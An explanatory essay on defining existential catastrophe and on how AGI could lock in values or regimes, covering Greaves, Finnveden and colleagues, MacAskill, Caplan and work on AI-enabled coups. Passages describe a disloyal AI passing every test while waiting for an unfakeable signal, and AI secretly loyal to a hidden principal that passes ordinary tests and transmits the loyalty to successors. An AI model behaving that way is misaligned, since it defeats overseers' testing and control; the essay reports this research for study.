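The usual method is conditioning, which means updating on the news that the event has occurred. Greaves uses a case called *Secret lock-in* to show what goes wrong with this method. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent. Let D be the event that the public finds out.

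Suppose people had put the chance that the regime would be permanent at 10%, and that a future after liberation is worth 80 and a future under the regime is worth 0. The expected value is 72. Conditioning on D raises the probability of permanence to nearly 100%, so the expected value drops to almost 0, and the discovery qualifies as an existential catastrophe. The discovery is strong evidence of a bad future, but it did not make the future any worse.

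Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which philosophers use in decision theory to separate what an action causes from what it merely indicates. Imaging moves the probability of each world in which D does not happen to the worlds that would result if D did happen. A world with a fragile regime becomes a world with a fragile regime and misleading evidence that it is permanent. The probability of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value at 72, so D is not a catastrophe. She does not hold this preference strongly, because counting D as a catastrophe would not lead anyone to spend money badly. Plausibly, people could do nothing to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely.

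To get the right answer for the takeover itself, one has to describe it fully. A "takeover that is in fact permanent" destroys nearly all value. But if the event is described only as "a takeover", which on the available evidence has a 10% chance of being permanent, the expected value might fall from 80 to 72, far too little to count under either α.

Imaging also deals with another worry in Carlsmith's footnote. If an existential catastrophe is any large drop in subjective expected value, then learning that the universe is much smaller than you thought could be one. The news would not change the size of the universe, so imaging on it leaves the expected value unchanged. Carlsmith would also want a standard for the probabilities. When someone gives a 50% chance that an event would be an existential catastrophe, he would rather they predict what they would conclude after, say, six months' thought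 than report doubts about their current opinion. Greaves's evidential probabilities provide such a standard, since the evidence supports particular probabilities even if people find them hard to work out.

Greaves's approach seems to exclude catastrophes that everyone already knows about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took power in 2010 and everybody knew it. By 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so conditioning on it changes nothing, and it would seem not to have been a catastrophe. To avoid this, Greaves judges the event by the probabilities that held before it occurred.

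Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead specified objective probabilities. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one of them explained that they did this so that discovering bad news would not itself be a catastrophe. A sceptic asked where such probabilities come from, and was told that they might be something like an average over many hypothetical observers. The sceptic replied that averaging subjective opinions does not produce anything objective.

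The chances in fundamental physics are no use for this purpose. If the laws of physics settle everything, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, and no event ever reduces the expected value. Greaves thinks that higher-level theories, such as those of biology, psychology and political science, might supply suitable chances. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and that estimate could make sense even in a deterministic world. But one would then have to choose which theory's chances to use, which is the main reason Greaves mildly prefers evidential probabilities.

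### Does the loss have to be permanent?

Bostrom's definition requires permanence, but the formula does not. Greaves examines this difference with a deliberately unrealistic case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. This century, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. The sadist dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life after 2200 goes on as normal.

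If the future after 2200 is worth 100 and the torture is worth −130, the total is −30, which is worse than if humanity had died out at once. This is an existential catastrophe under the formula. Greaves still adds permanence to her preferred definition, because the cases that worry people in practice all lower the value of the whole future.

Even then, whether the case counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "permanent" means. The loss is permanent measured from today, since nothing that happens after 2200 can undo the torture. Greaves uses a stricter definition, which requires that the future from every later date onwards has also lost a large fraction of its value. The sadist's torture does not meet that definition, because the future from 2200 onwards is as good as it would have been anyway. Greaves excludes the case on the grounds that it will not happen, so someone who thinks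 a short burst of suffering on that scale is a real danger does not have that reason to accept the restriction.

### Why have a threshold at all?

Any definition with a threshold turns a range of better and worse futures into a yes-or-no question. Bostrom said that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their value varies continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that it probably varies continuously. For example, a stable global dictatorship could be anywhere from as bad as possible to as good as possible, depending on what the dictator wants.

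The paper gives a case in which concentrating on existential catastrophe leads to the wrong choice. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make all of the future 5% less valuable. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the value of the future if people do avoid it. Choosing the government changes the expected value by

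(change in P) × (old K) + (new P) × (change in K) = 1% × 100 + 100% × (−5) = −4.

Anyone who wants only to minimise existential risk would choose the government, and that choice would make the future worse. A permanent loss of 5% is far below either value of α, so it would not count towards any estimate of existential risk.

### Definitions without value judgements

These difficulties all arise from measuring value, and people disagree about value. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one critic complained that their definition depends entirely on what "value" means. He suggested that devout Christians might consider proof that their religion was a hoax an existential catastrophe.

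Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. Researchers in scientific settings that discourage talk of good and bad might discuss existential risk more readily if the definition avoided such talk. People with different values could also use the same definition.

Greaves doubts that either consideration is decisive. Scientists can investigate a specific event, such as a regime using AI to lock itself in, without using value-laden terms, and leave others to explain why the event matters. Under a descriptive definition, people with different values would agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but still disagree about how bad those events are, which is not clearly better than disagreeing about which events count.

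A good descriptive definition is also hard to find. Extinction is descriptive but too narrow. Another participant in the discussion mentioned Daniel Dewey's suggestion that existential risk is a reduction in the number of options available, but objected that counting options objectively would ultimately mean counting arrangements of particles, which nobody cares about. Greaves sees a use for adding some descriptive conditions, as she does with permanence, because they direct attention to the realistic cases. However, they also make the definition more complicated and cover fewer of the possible cases.

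### Those who do not think extinction very bad

Greaves's formula uses extinction as its benchmark, so it works only if extinction would be an enormous loss. Some people deny that it would be. They may think that morality concerns people who will exist anyway, that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness, or that humans do so much harm to other animals that the world would be better off without them.

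Under these views, the formula gives strange results. If extinction would reduce value by only 1 point, any event that reduces it by more than 0.9 is an existential catastrophe when α is 90%. If extinction would be an improvement, say from −100 to 0, the right side of the inequality becomes −90. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −90, so it counts as an existential catastrophe.

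People who hold these views can still regard a permanent dictatorship as one of the worst things that could happen, so they need a word for it. Greaves says they would have to choose a different benchmark, depending on why they do not mind extinction. Someone who does not mind it because of how humans treat animals could measure losses against the value of human lives alone. Greaves leaves the details open.

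### Three futures under human control

The table applies the definitions to a permanent dictatorship, vast suffering under human rule, and a comfortable civilisation that wastes most of its prospects. It assumes that extinction would be very bad.

| An existential catastrophe is | Permanent dictatorship | Vast suffering | Comfortable but wasteful civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | No | No | No |
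| A large drop in the value of the best future still possible | No, if there is any chance of escape | No, if the rulers could still end it | No, because people could still choose better |
| Destruction of potential (Bostrom, Ord) | Yes, if little of value remains possible | Yes, if it permanently ruins the future | Yes, if the waste is locked in |
| Loss of most actual value | Yes, if it lasts and its rule is bad enough | Yes, if it cancels most of the good | Yes, if an event caused the waste |
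| Permanent loss of most expected value (Greaves) | Yes, if the loss exceeds α | Yes, if the loss exceeds α and lasts | Only if an event made a much better future less likely |

The dictatorship fits the broader definitions most easily, and Greaves and Ord both have it in mind. But a dictator who ruled for the good of everyone might leave the future with most of its value, and under these definitions that would not be an existential catastrophe, however unjust the dictatorship was.

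Vast suffering can be a greater loss than extinction. If it reduced the expected value of the future from 80 to −40, the loss would be 150% of the loss from extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain, and suggests that the same future with ten times as many victims might be ten times as bad. Both futures would be existential catastrophes, as would painless extinction, but the three are hardly equally bad. However, vast suffering does not always qualify as an existential catastrophe. Suppose humans flourish, adding 80 to the value of the future, while digital minds suffer enough to subtract 35. The total is 45, a loss of 44% from 80, which is below even the lower α.

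The definitions disagree most about a comfortable civilisation that falls far short of its potential. Bostrom's category of "unconsummated realization" fits it well if its people can never change course. If they can, Convergence Analysis would say that humanity still has its potential but is failing to use it, which is not an existential catastrophe.

Under the expected-value definition, the size of a loss depends on how likely better futures were beforehand. Suppose a great future is worth 100, a comfortable one is worth 10, and the two are equally likely. The expected value is 55, and ending up with the comfortable future loses 82% of it. If the great future has only a 2% chance and the comfortable one 98%, the expected value is 11.8, and ending up with the comfortable future loses only 15%. The loss would therefore be small for a civilisation that was always likely to fall short of a great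 future.

A bad long-term outcome may also involve no event that could count as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a planet where life could have arisen but never does. They find it clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it went through an existential catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves similarly says that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one is not. If humanity never settled space because nobody got round to it, there might be no catastrophe under her definition. An irrevocable treaty against settlement would be an event, and it could count as a catastrophe even if the people who signed it lived exactly as they would have without it.

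## How values or a regime could be made permanent

On Greaves's preferred definition, a dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if the loss it causes is permanent, and no dictatorship has come close to that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

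Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or rulers are so firmly fixed that later change is very unlikely. Ord describes locked-in features as almost impossible to change, but this has the same problem as his notion of potential, because a dictator could always change course even if he never will. Finnveden and colleagues therefore define a feature of the future as locked in once real doubt about how it would turn out has been greatly reduced. Society can keep changing after that. For example, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China might each change governments many times but could still end up in predictably different places.

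### What has ended regimes so far

Rulers die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without ageing, the average dictator would rule only about four years longer, so most lose power for other reasons. AI systems do not age, and medical advances might stop people ageing too. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

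Some rebellions succeed because soldiers and officials join them or do nothing to stop them. Others defeat an army that stays loyal. AI soldiers and officials that shared the regime's goals would not defect, and a regime that could manufacture them in any number would greatly outnumber the rebels.

Foreign rivals can end a regime by conquering it, as the Spanish and their local allies did when the Aztec empire had lasted about a century. They can also end it by showing its members that people live better elsewhere. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because it would have no foreign rivals.

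New technology changes what people believe and which beliefs give a society an advantage. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when nothing important remained to invent. It could end sooner if one group were so far ahead that no new invention would let a group with different values overtake it.

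MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. Past upheaval is weak evidence of future upheaval if its causes are about to disappear. Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with a fixed chance per century of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Even if that chance is only 1%, the chance of entering one within 500 centuries is about 99%. The chance per century might instead fall over time, but if it fell permanently to almost zero, society would already be stable in at least one respect.

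### Storing values and applying them

The first step in *AGI and Lock-in* is to preserve the values themselves. Unlike a written text, a stored mind could answer new questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. The stored mind might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders.

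People could copy such a mind exactly and repair any damage to it. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a particular point, taking the majority version reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The method works only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a data centre would destroy every copy there, so the institution would keep copies on different continents and later on different planets.

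A useful AI system has to learn, and learning may change its goals even if its hardware works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about preventing this than about storage. They propose giving the final say to minds that have learned as little as possible since the institution's founding. When a new dilemma arises, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original judge and tells it only what it needs to know. It can also start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss the dilemma. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

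AI systems with more experience of the world would do most of the daily work. The institution would reset them often, have AI supervisors check what they did, and test their loyalty in simulated crises. A disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that the testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could guard against this by supervising any system that received such a signal, and by using tools that reveal a system's goals from its internal computations.

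All of this assumes that people can give AI systems the goals they choose. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of this. Human-level systems would be enough, their goals could differ slightly from the founders', and a dominant institution could ban any AI that was cheaper or faster but less trustworthy. If people deploy AGI widely without solving even this version, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, as in Carlsmith's argument.

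### Defending the institution

The next part of the argument starts from an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily, however it got there. Natural disasters would pose little threat to it. Ord puts the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AI systems would be safer than people because they cannot catch diseases and could run on nuclear power while dust from a volcano or an asteroid blocked the sun.

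The institution could control its population by assigning an AI system to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues put the price of renting computing power comparable to a human brain's at about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expected it to keep falling. They doubt that a regime would need so much surveillance. It would have to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space, but it could probably ignore most other dissent. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a single flaw might affect every part of a centralised system.

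How long the institution could last depends on further assumptions.

| Duration | Additional requirements | Confidence that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of years | None beyond loyal AI and dominance on Earth | Especially high |
| Billions of years | Settling space before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, and surviving any contact with aliens | Lower |
| A trillion years | The same, and no unexpected physical event that destroys everything | More likely than not, leaving aliens aside |

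The report's most confident estimate is that a regime could last millions of years, because one that stayed on Earth could halt economic growth and all progress in technology and philosophy. To last longer, it would have to develop the technology to leave Earth without changing its values. The report estimates what people could build, but not how likely anyone is to build it.

### Lock-in without a tyrant

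Several of the mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* work even if nobody seizes power. One is a binding agreement, such as a treaty between two countries that design all their military and police AI systems to enforce it. Each country would need to inspect the other's systems to check that they had this goal, which requires a much better understanding of AI than people have now. Such a treaty could prevent a war that neither side wants, but if the negotiators left out any way to amend it, it could also preserve a mistake for as long as the systems last.

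The first division of space could have the same effect. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever receives one could keep it indefinitely, and later trade would start from the original shares. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour the most powerful groups at the time of settlement, and an auction would favour the richest. The division could happen soon after AI speeds up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way at close to the speed of light.

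People will also choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps one day those of their children. A dictator could design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would then have no need to spy on them. In a free society, well-meaning parents and companies might give their children and AI systems the ordinary moral views of their time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation takes their place. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop in a society whose new members all agreed with the old ones.

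Adults might also make their own values permanent. A religious believer who could edit his own mind might make his faith immune to evidence. Others might do the same with their political loyalties because their friends expected it. This matters for the long term if such people also live and hold power for a very long time.

These arrangements don't have to be secure at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can keep power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether they succeed depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. If they had a 90% chance of surviving each period, they would have about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to reach a million years. If the risk started at 10% but halved with each period, they would have about an 81% chance of keeping power forever.

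MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his own judgement rather than the result of a model.

### Feedback between language models and their users

A society might also lock in a belief by accident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the next round of training data.

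In the paper's mathematical model, an AI advises people who are estimating the same unknown quantity. Everyone keeps taking imperfect measurements, so with enough time they should all find the right answer. But the AI forms its view by combining theirs, and each person treats its answer as independent evidence. They therefore count their own opinions twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident people and passes their overconfidence on to everyone.

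Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Each trip round the loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the result is 1 or less, the new measurements eventually prevail and everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, confidence grows so fast that new measurements hardly count, and the group has no chance of converging on exactly the right answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the result past 1. However, the theorem does not give the size of the final error, and even a group that settles very close to the truth counts as failing to converge on it. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population does not automatically cross the threshold.

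They then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents running on a small OpenAI model. Another copy of the model played a trusted authority that saw the agents' opinions and announced a summary of them. The agents discussed four questions from Reddit, including whether population decline would be good for future generations. On every question, their opinions clustered near one extreme. In one case, opinions started evenly balanced on a scale from 0 to 1 and clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the experimenters had told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence.

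To study real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, with related concepts close together, and focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, when the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

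The results were mixed. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. As the hypothesis predicts, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, but for one of those dates most of the other measures showed no clear effect. When the researchers tracked the most active 1% of users individually, all six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain what caused the drops. Even a real loss of diversity would not be lock-in, because people could take up other ideas the following year.

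*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It compared a larger release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat had unusually many expert users and a large share of automated requests, some of which Qiu and colleagues had filtered out. Individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, and most of the change in the population came from new users who behaved differently. If the same is true of WildChat, its diversity may have fallen because the mix of users changed, not because individuals changed their minds.

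Experiments have found that chatbots can shift people's values, but not that they make everyone's values the same. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to give advice on real dilemmas. Those who first talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal advancement than those who read a fixed AI-written text. The difference had almost vanished by the next task, and the participants did not converge on a common ranking of values. The effects of deliberate persuasion lasted longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and the effect remained two weeks later. A neutral chatbot had no effect. Deliberate persuasion is more worrying as a tool a ruler could use than as evidence that values could be locked in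 by accident.

Studies of groups have also had mixed results. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, had networks of 25 participants pass on and revise statements about whether red meat causes disease. Opinions varied less when half the participants were AI agents (variance 0.20) than when all were people (0.45), but the researchers ran each of these conditions only once. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that entries to programming contests had grown more alike in wording since 2019 but not in approach. None of these studies retrained a model on the beliefs it had influenced, so nobody has tested the whole loop under controlled conditions.

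### Would it really last?

Some people who think about the far future believe that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade. MacAskill replies that this view would also undermine the usual case against AI takeover. AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so calling takeover a catastrophe means judging that their civilisation would be worse than ours. Anyone willing to make that judgement can also judge whether a free world would be better than a dictatorship.

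In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's earlier book on the subject, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) argues that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. People change their minds during their lives, and cities, clubs and nations also change, though they can outlive all their members. A dictator might become kinder after a thousand years, or bored. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to create an institution that they could not later change themselves. MacAskill answers that a dictator would face little pressure to reconsider, because he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed. If a ruler kept the power to change course, the future would stay open, but it would depend on what one person decided.

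The AI that enforces the values might also fail. Hanson observes that software never dies but still decays and changes. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, thinks that agents have strong reasons to preserve their goals but that this looks very difficult in complex, chaotic systems. Resetting AI systems and comparing many copies would deal with random drift, but would work less well against a flaw that every copy shared, because all the copies might accept the same bad argument. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could ban whole areas of inquiry, including philosophy. It would still have to recognise a dangerous argument without being persuaded by it. They propose giving this job to supervisors who see only a summary, or to weaker systems designed to detect such arguments.

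Hanson also sees no good reason to assume one power will defeat all the others. He thinks this would require a single AI to improve extremely quickly, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill expects an explosion in AI capabilities to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. If he is wrong and several powers survive, treaties or strong defences could still make the balance between them permanent. But if attacking stays easier than defending, and nobody can verify a treaty, competition will probably keep changing who rules and what they value.

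Hanson adds that even a power that controlled Earth completely would probably meet aliens in about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. Whether that matters depends on how long humanity could otherwise have flourished. If it could have flourished for a trillion years, and every year is equally valuable, a dictatorship that ended after a billion years would destroy only 0.1% of the value, far too little to count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition. The loss would be much larger if the aliens had meanwhile settled most of the space that humans could have reached, or if they then conquered the survivors.

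Even perfectly preserved values need interpretation. Suppose an institution must protect democracy forever, and people then create digital minds that can copy themselves a million times overnight. The founders may never have considered whether each copy should get a vote. A fresh copy of the original judge could decide, but its answer might depend on how someone explained the situation. Using several judges who heard the evidence in different orders would make the answer less arbitrary. If they still disagreed, Finnveden and colleagues suggest, the institution could choose an option that was certainly not catastrophic and avoid the question in future. This would protect the institution's central aims better than it would protect its detailed policies.

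The range of values that could be locked in may also be narrower than the argument supposes. If moral truths exist and careful thinkers eventually discover them, institutions that started with very different values might end up behaving in similar ways. Finnveden and colleagues accept that, in that case, an institution could keep its original values only by refusing to do some kinds of philosophy.

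### When lock-in is desirable

Lock-in is not bad in itself. A constitution that bans torture is meant to outlast the government that adopts it, and many people would be glad if no later majority could ever repeal the ban. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may even be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent, because a world without any lasting rules could turn into a permanent dictatorship at any time.

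The danger is making the wrong things permanent, or leaving no way to correct them. The US Constitution of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. If machines had enforced that text exactly, with no possibility of amendment, they would still be returning people to slavery today. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It would permanently protect elections and free debate but leave most laws open to change.

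Such an institution would need the power to stop anyone who tried to end the elections. Hanson objects to this kind of safeguard because he thinks a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. A narrower mandate would reduce that risk. Guards who could only stop a coup or an attempt to cancel an election would have less opportunity to impose their own values than a world authority with a general duty to supervise moral progress.

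## Bad permanent futures ruled by people

A permanent institution could protect free elections, but it could also protect something terrible. Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a future in which civilisation survives but cannot escape from a form that has little or no value. He sorts these dystopias into three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one.

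Human rulers clearly hold power in an enforced dystopia, and the majority clearly holds it in a desired one. In a world that nobody wants, people may be unable to use the power they have, even if AI has not taken power from anyone.

### A world nobody wants

People who each act sensibly can still create a world they all hate. When every fishing crew gains by catching as much as it can, whatever the other crews do, the crews empty the sea and end up poorer than if they had all held back. The EA Forum entry also describes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society requires everyone to give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and to unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the shocks, but anyone who alone stops the shocks or refuses to join in the killing will be killed. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, which means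 nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, even if everyone would do better by changing together.

Such a society would probably not last if humans enforced its rules. Two friends could privately agree to skip the shocks, and the agreement could spread until too few people were willing to carry out the killings. If machines enforced the rules, people could not escape this way. Similarly, two governments that came to regret an unamendable treaty could be stuck with it if their AI systems enforced it.

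Carlsmith's argument does not cover this outcome, because the machines do exactly what their makers asked. Whether people have kept control depends on how control is defined. By the definition Chin and Chiodo propose, these people have lost it, because they cannot stop something they all want to stop.

### A world enforced by a few

The best-known enforced dystopia is the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the EA Forum entry suggests North Korea as a real example on a local scale. Such states are usually totalitarian, meaning that a small leadership demands complete obedience in every part of life. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in less than a century.

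None of the main totalitarian regimes stayed totalitarian for long. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan (2008) considers whether this was inevitable or lucky. He explains in extracts posted on the economics site Econlib (2005) that totalitarianism hardly belongs in such a book if it always ends on its own. But if it ended early by accident, and future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes, it is one of the most important dangers to prevent.

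Caplan argues that totalitarian rulers face a dilemma. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. If it lets its future leaders learn from the outside world, what they see there undermines their faith, but if it isolates them, it falls dangerously behind freer and more inventive rivals. Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards a world government. AI could ease the dilemma even without a world government, because a regime whose machines did its research would have less need to send its brightest young officials abroad.

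In the comments on Caplan's extracts, readers disagreed about whether a democratic world government would be safe. One argued that governments already ignore written limits on their power, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to flee. Another replied that a would-be despot in a world government would lack the foreign enemies that rulers use to justify emergency powers. The first argument is stronger, since a despot can find enemies at home.

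On Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his estimate that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork. It is not an estimate of permanent rule, since a regime that lasted a thousand years could still leave most of the future intact. He made the estimate in 2008, when a ruler still needed human police, censors and soldiers.

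His account mainly concerns how long a regime would last once it ruled. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a few people could seize power, even in a democracy. Taking over a country now requires a great deal of help, and they argue that advanced AI would remove this protection, which people rarely notice. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader whose AI systems could fight, run the ministries and watch the population would not have to worry about such refusals. The systems would only need to obey whoever was in charge, and many governments would want that in the systems they bought.

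An AI system might also be secretly loyal to somebody else. It would serve the public normally and pass ordinary tests, but at a decisive moment it would act for the person who had built in the loyalty. That person might be a senior figure at an AI company, and the generals who deployed the system might not know about the loyalty. If AI systems helped to build their successors, a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to them.

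The third danger comes from unequal access. If only a handful of people at one company or in one government could use the strongest models, they would have the equivalent of a huge staff of excellent strategists, engineers and hackers, none of whom would leak information to the press. Their advantage would depend on how far those models were ahead of everyone else's. A lead of a few months might be decisive if AI were improving very quickly, but might not matter much if it were improving slowly.

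These dangers call for different protections. Strict rules about what military AI may do would help against a president who openly gives it illegal orders, but not against a hidden loyalty, which inspectors would have to find before the system was deployed. Giving courts, legislatures and several companies access to equally strong models would reduce the advantage of any one group. But more people would also have access to those models, making theft and other misuse harder to prevent.

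A group that took power in an AI-enabled coup would already have much of what it needed to keep power. Its rule would not necessarily be dystopian or permanent, since the group might rule mildly or its members might fall out with one another.

### A world most people want

Even if no one seizes power, most people could want a terrible future because they are badly wrong about what is right, as slaveholding societies were. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that we are probably making a mistake of this kind now. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that has very many victims and implicates much of society. He assumes that even sincere people can make moral mistakes. For example, a Nazi who honestly believed that he was improving the world was still doing something monstrous.

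Williams begins with historical examples. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, unlike the barbarians, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Crusaders tortured and killed in the name of a God they called just. Nearly every society has had horrific moral blind spots, and most didn't know it. Williams thinks it would be naive to suppose ours is the first without any. He argues that the first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

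His other argument is that there are a great many ways to go wrong. A society could be mistaken about who matters morally, what harms them, how to divide resources fairly, when to punish, when to go to war, or what it owes to distant and future people. Often it could err in either direction, for instance by fighting too many wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants. Suppose you are 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophically wrong. The probability that none of them is wrong is then

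0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%,

so there is a 54% chance that at least one is.

The 54% figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. If being right about one practice guaranteed being right about all of them, the chance of at least one mistake would be only 5%. If no two of the mistakes could both be real, it would be 15 × 5% = 75%. Williams expects the true figure to be higher than 54% because he can think of many more than 15 candidates, gives some of them more than a 5% chance, and notes that many exclude one another. But a society that reasons well about one moral question will probably reason well about others, and this correlation lowers the chance of at least one mistake.

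Even a small chance that a practice is wrong can matter if it has enough victims. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and killing is wrong in proportion to the victim's consciousness, this is as wrong as killing a million people a year, which is roughly the scale Williams has in mind.

A society could commit a moral catastrophe on this scale and still contain a great deal of value, so the catastrophe alone would not make it a dystopia in Ord's sense. It would also not be an existential catastrophe if people later recognised it and stopped. Lock-in would make stopping much less likely. Suppose a practice has a million victims a year, and each century there is a 20% chance that society abandons it. On average it will last five centuries and have 500 million victims. If lock-in reduces the chance to 0.001% per century, the average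 rises to ten million years and ten trillion victims, even if the number of victims per year never grows.

The United States once came close to attempting such a lock-in. In 1861, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and barred later amendments on the matter. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war, but too few states ratified it. Williams thinks even the defenders of slavery should have rejected it, because they might have been wrong. A future society could do something similar with equally good intentions and much better tools. With enthusiastic majority support, it might instruct its AI systems to uphold its most cherished principles forever.

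Defenders of open societies can reply that free countries abolished slavery, gave women the vote and ended legal segregation because people could argue, publish, organise and change the law. If this process continues, present wrongs will probably end too. On this view, a society has little to fear from its current mistakes unless it loses these freedoms.

Williams agrees that correction is the answer, but he doubts that our societies are good at it. They must recognise a wrong before they can correct it. A philosopher may know that it is wrong to kill conscious animals, a scientist that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer how to make a net that spares them, but none of this helps the dolphins until someone combines the knowledge and persuades fishers or lawmakers. Many citizens and legislators still reject evolution and human-caused climate change, although scientists largely agree on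 both.

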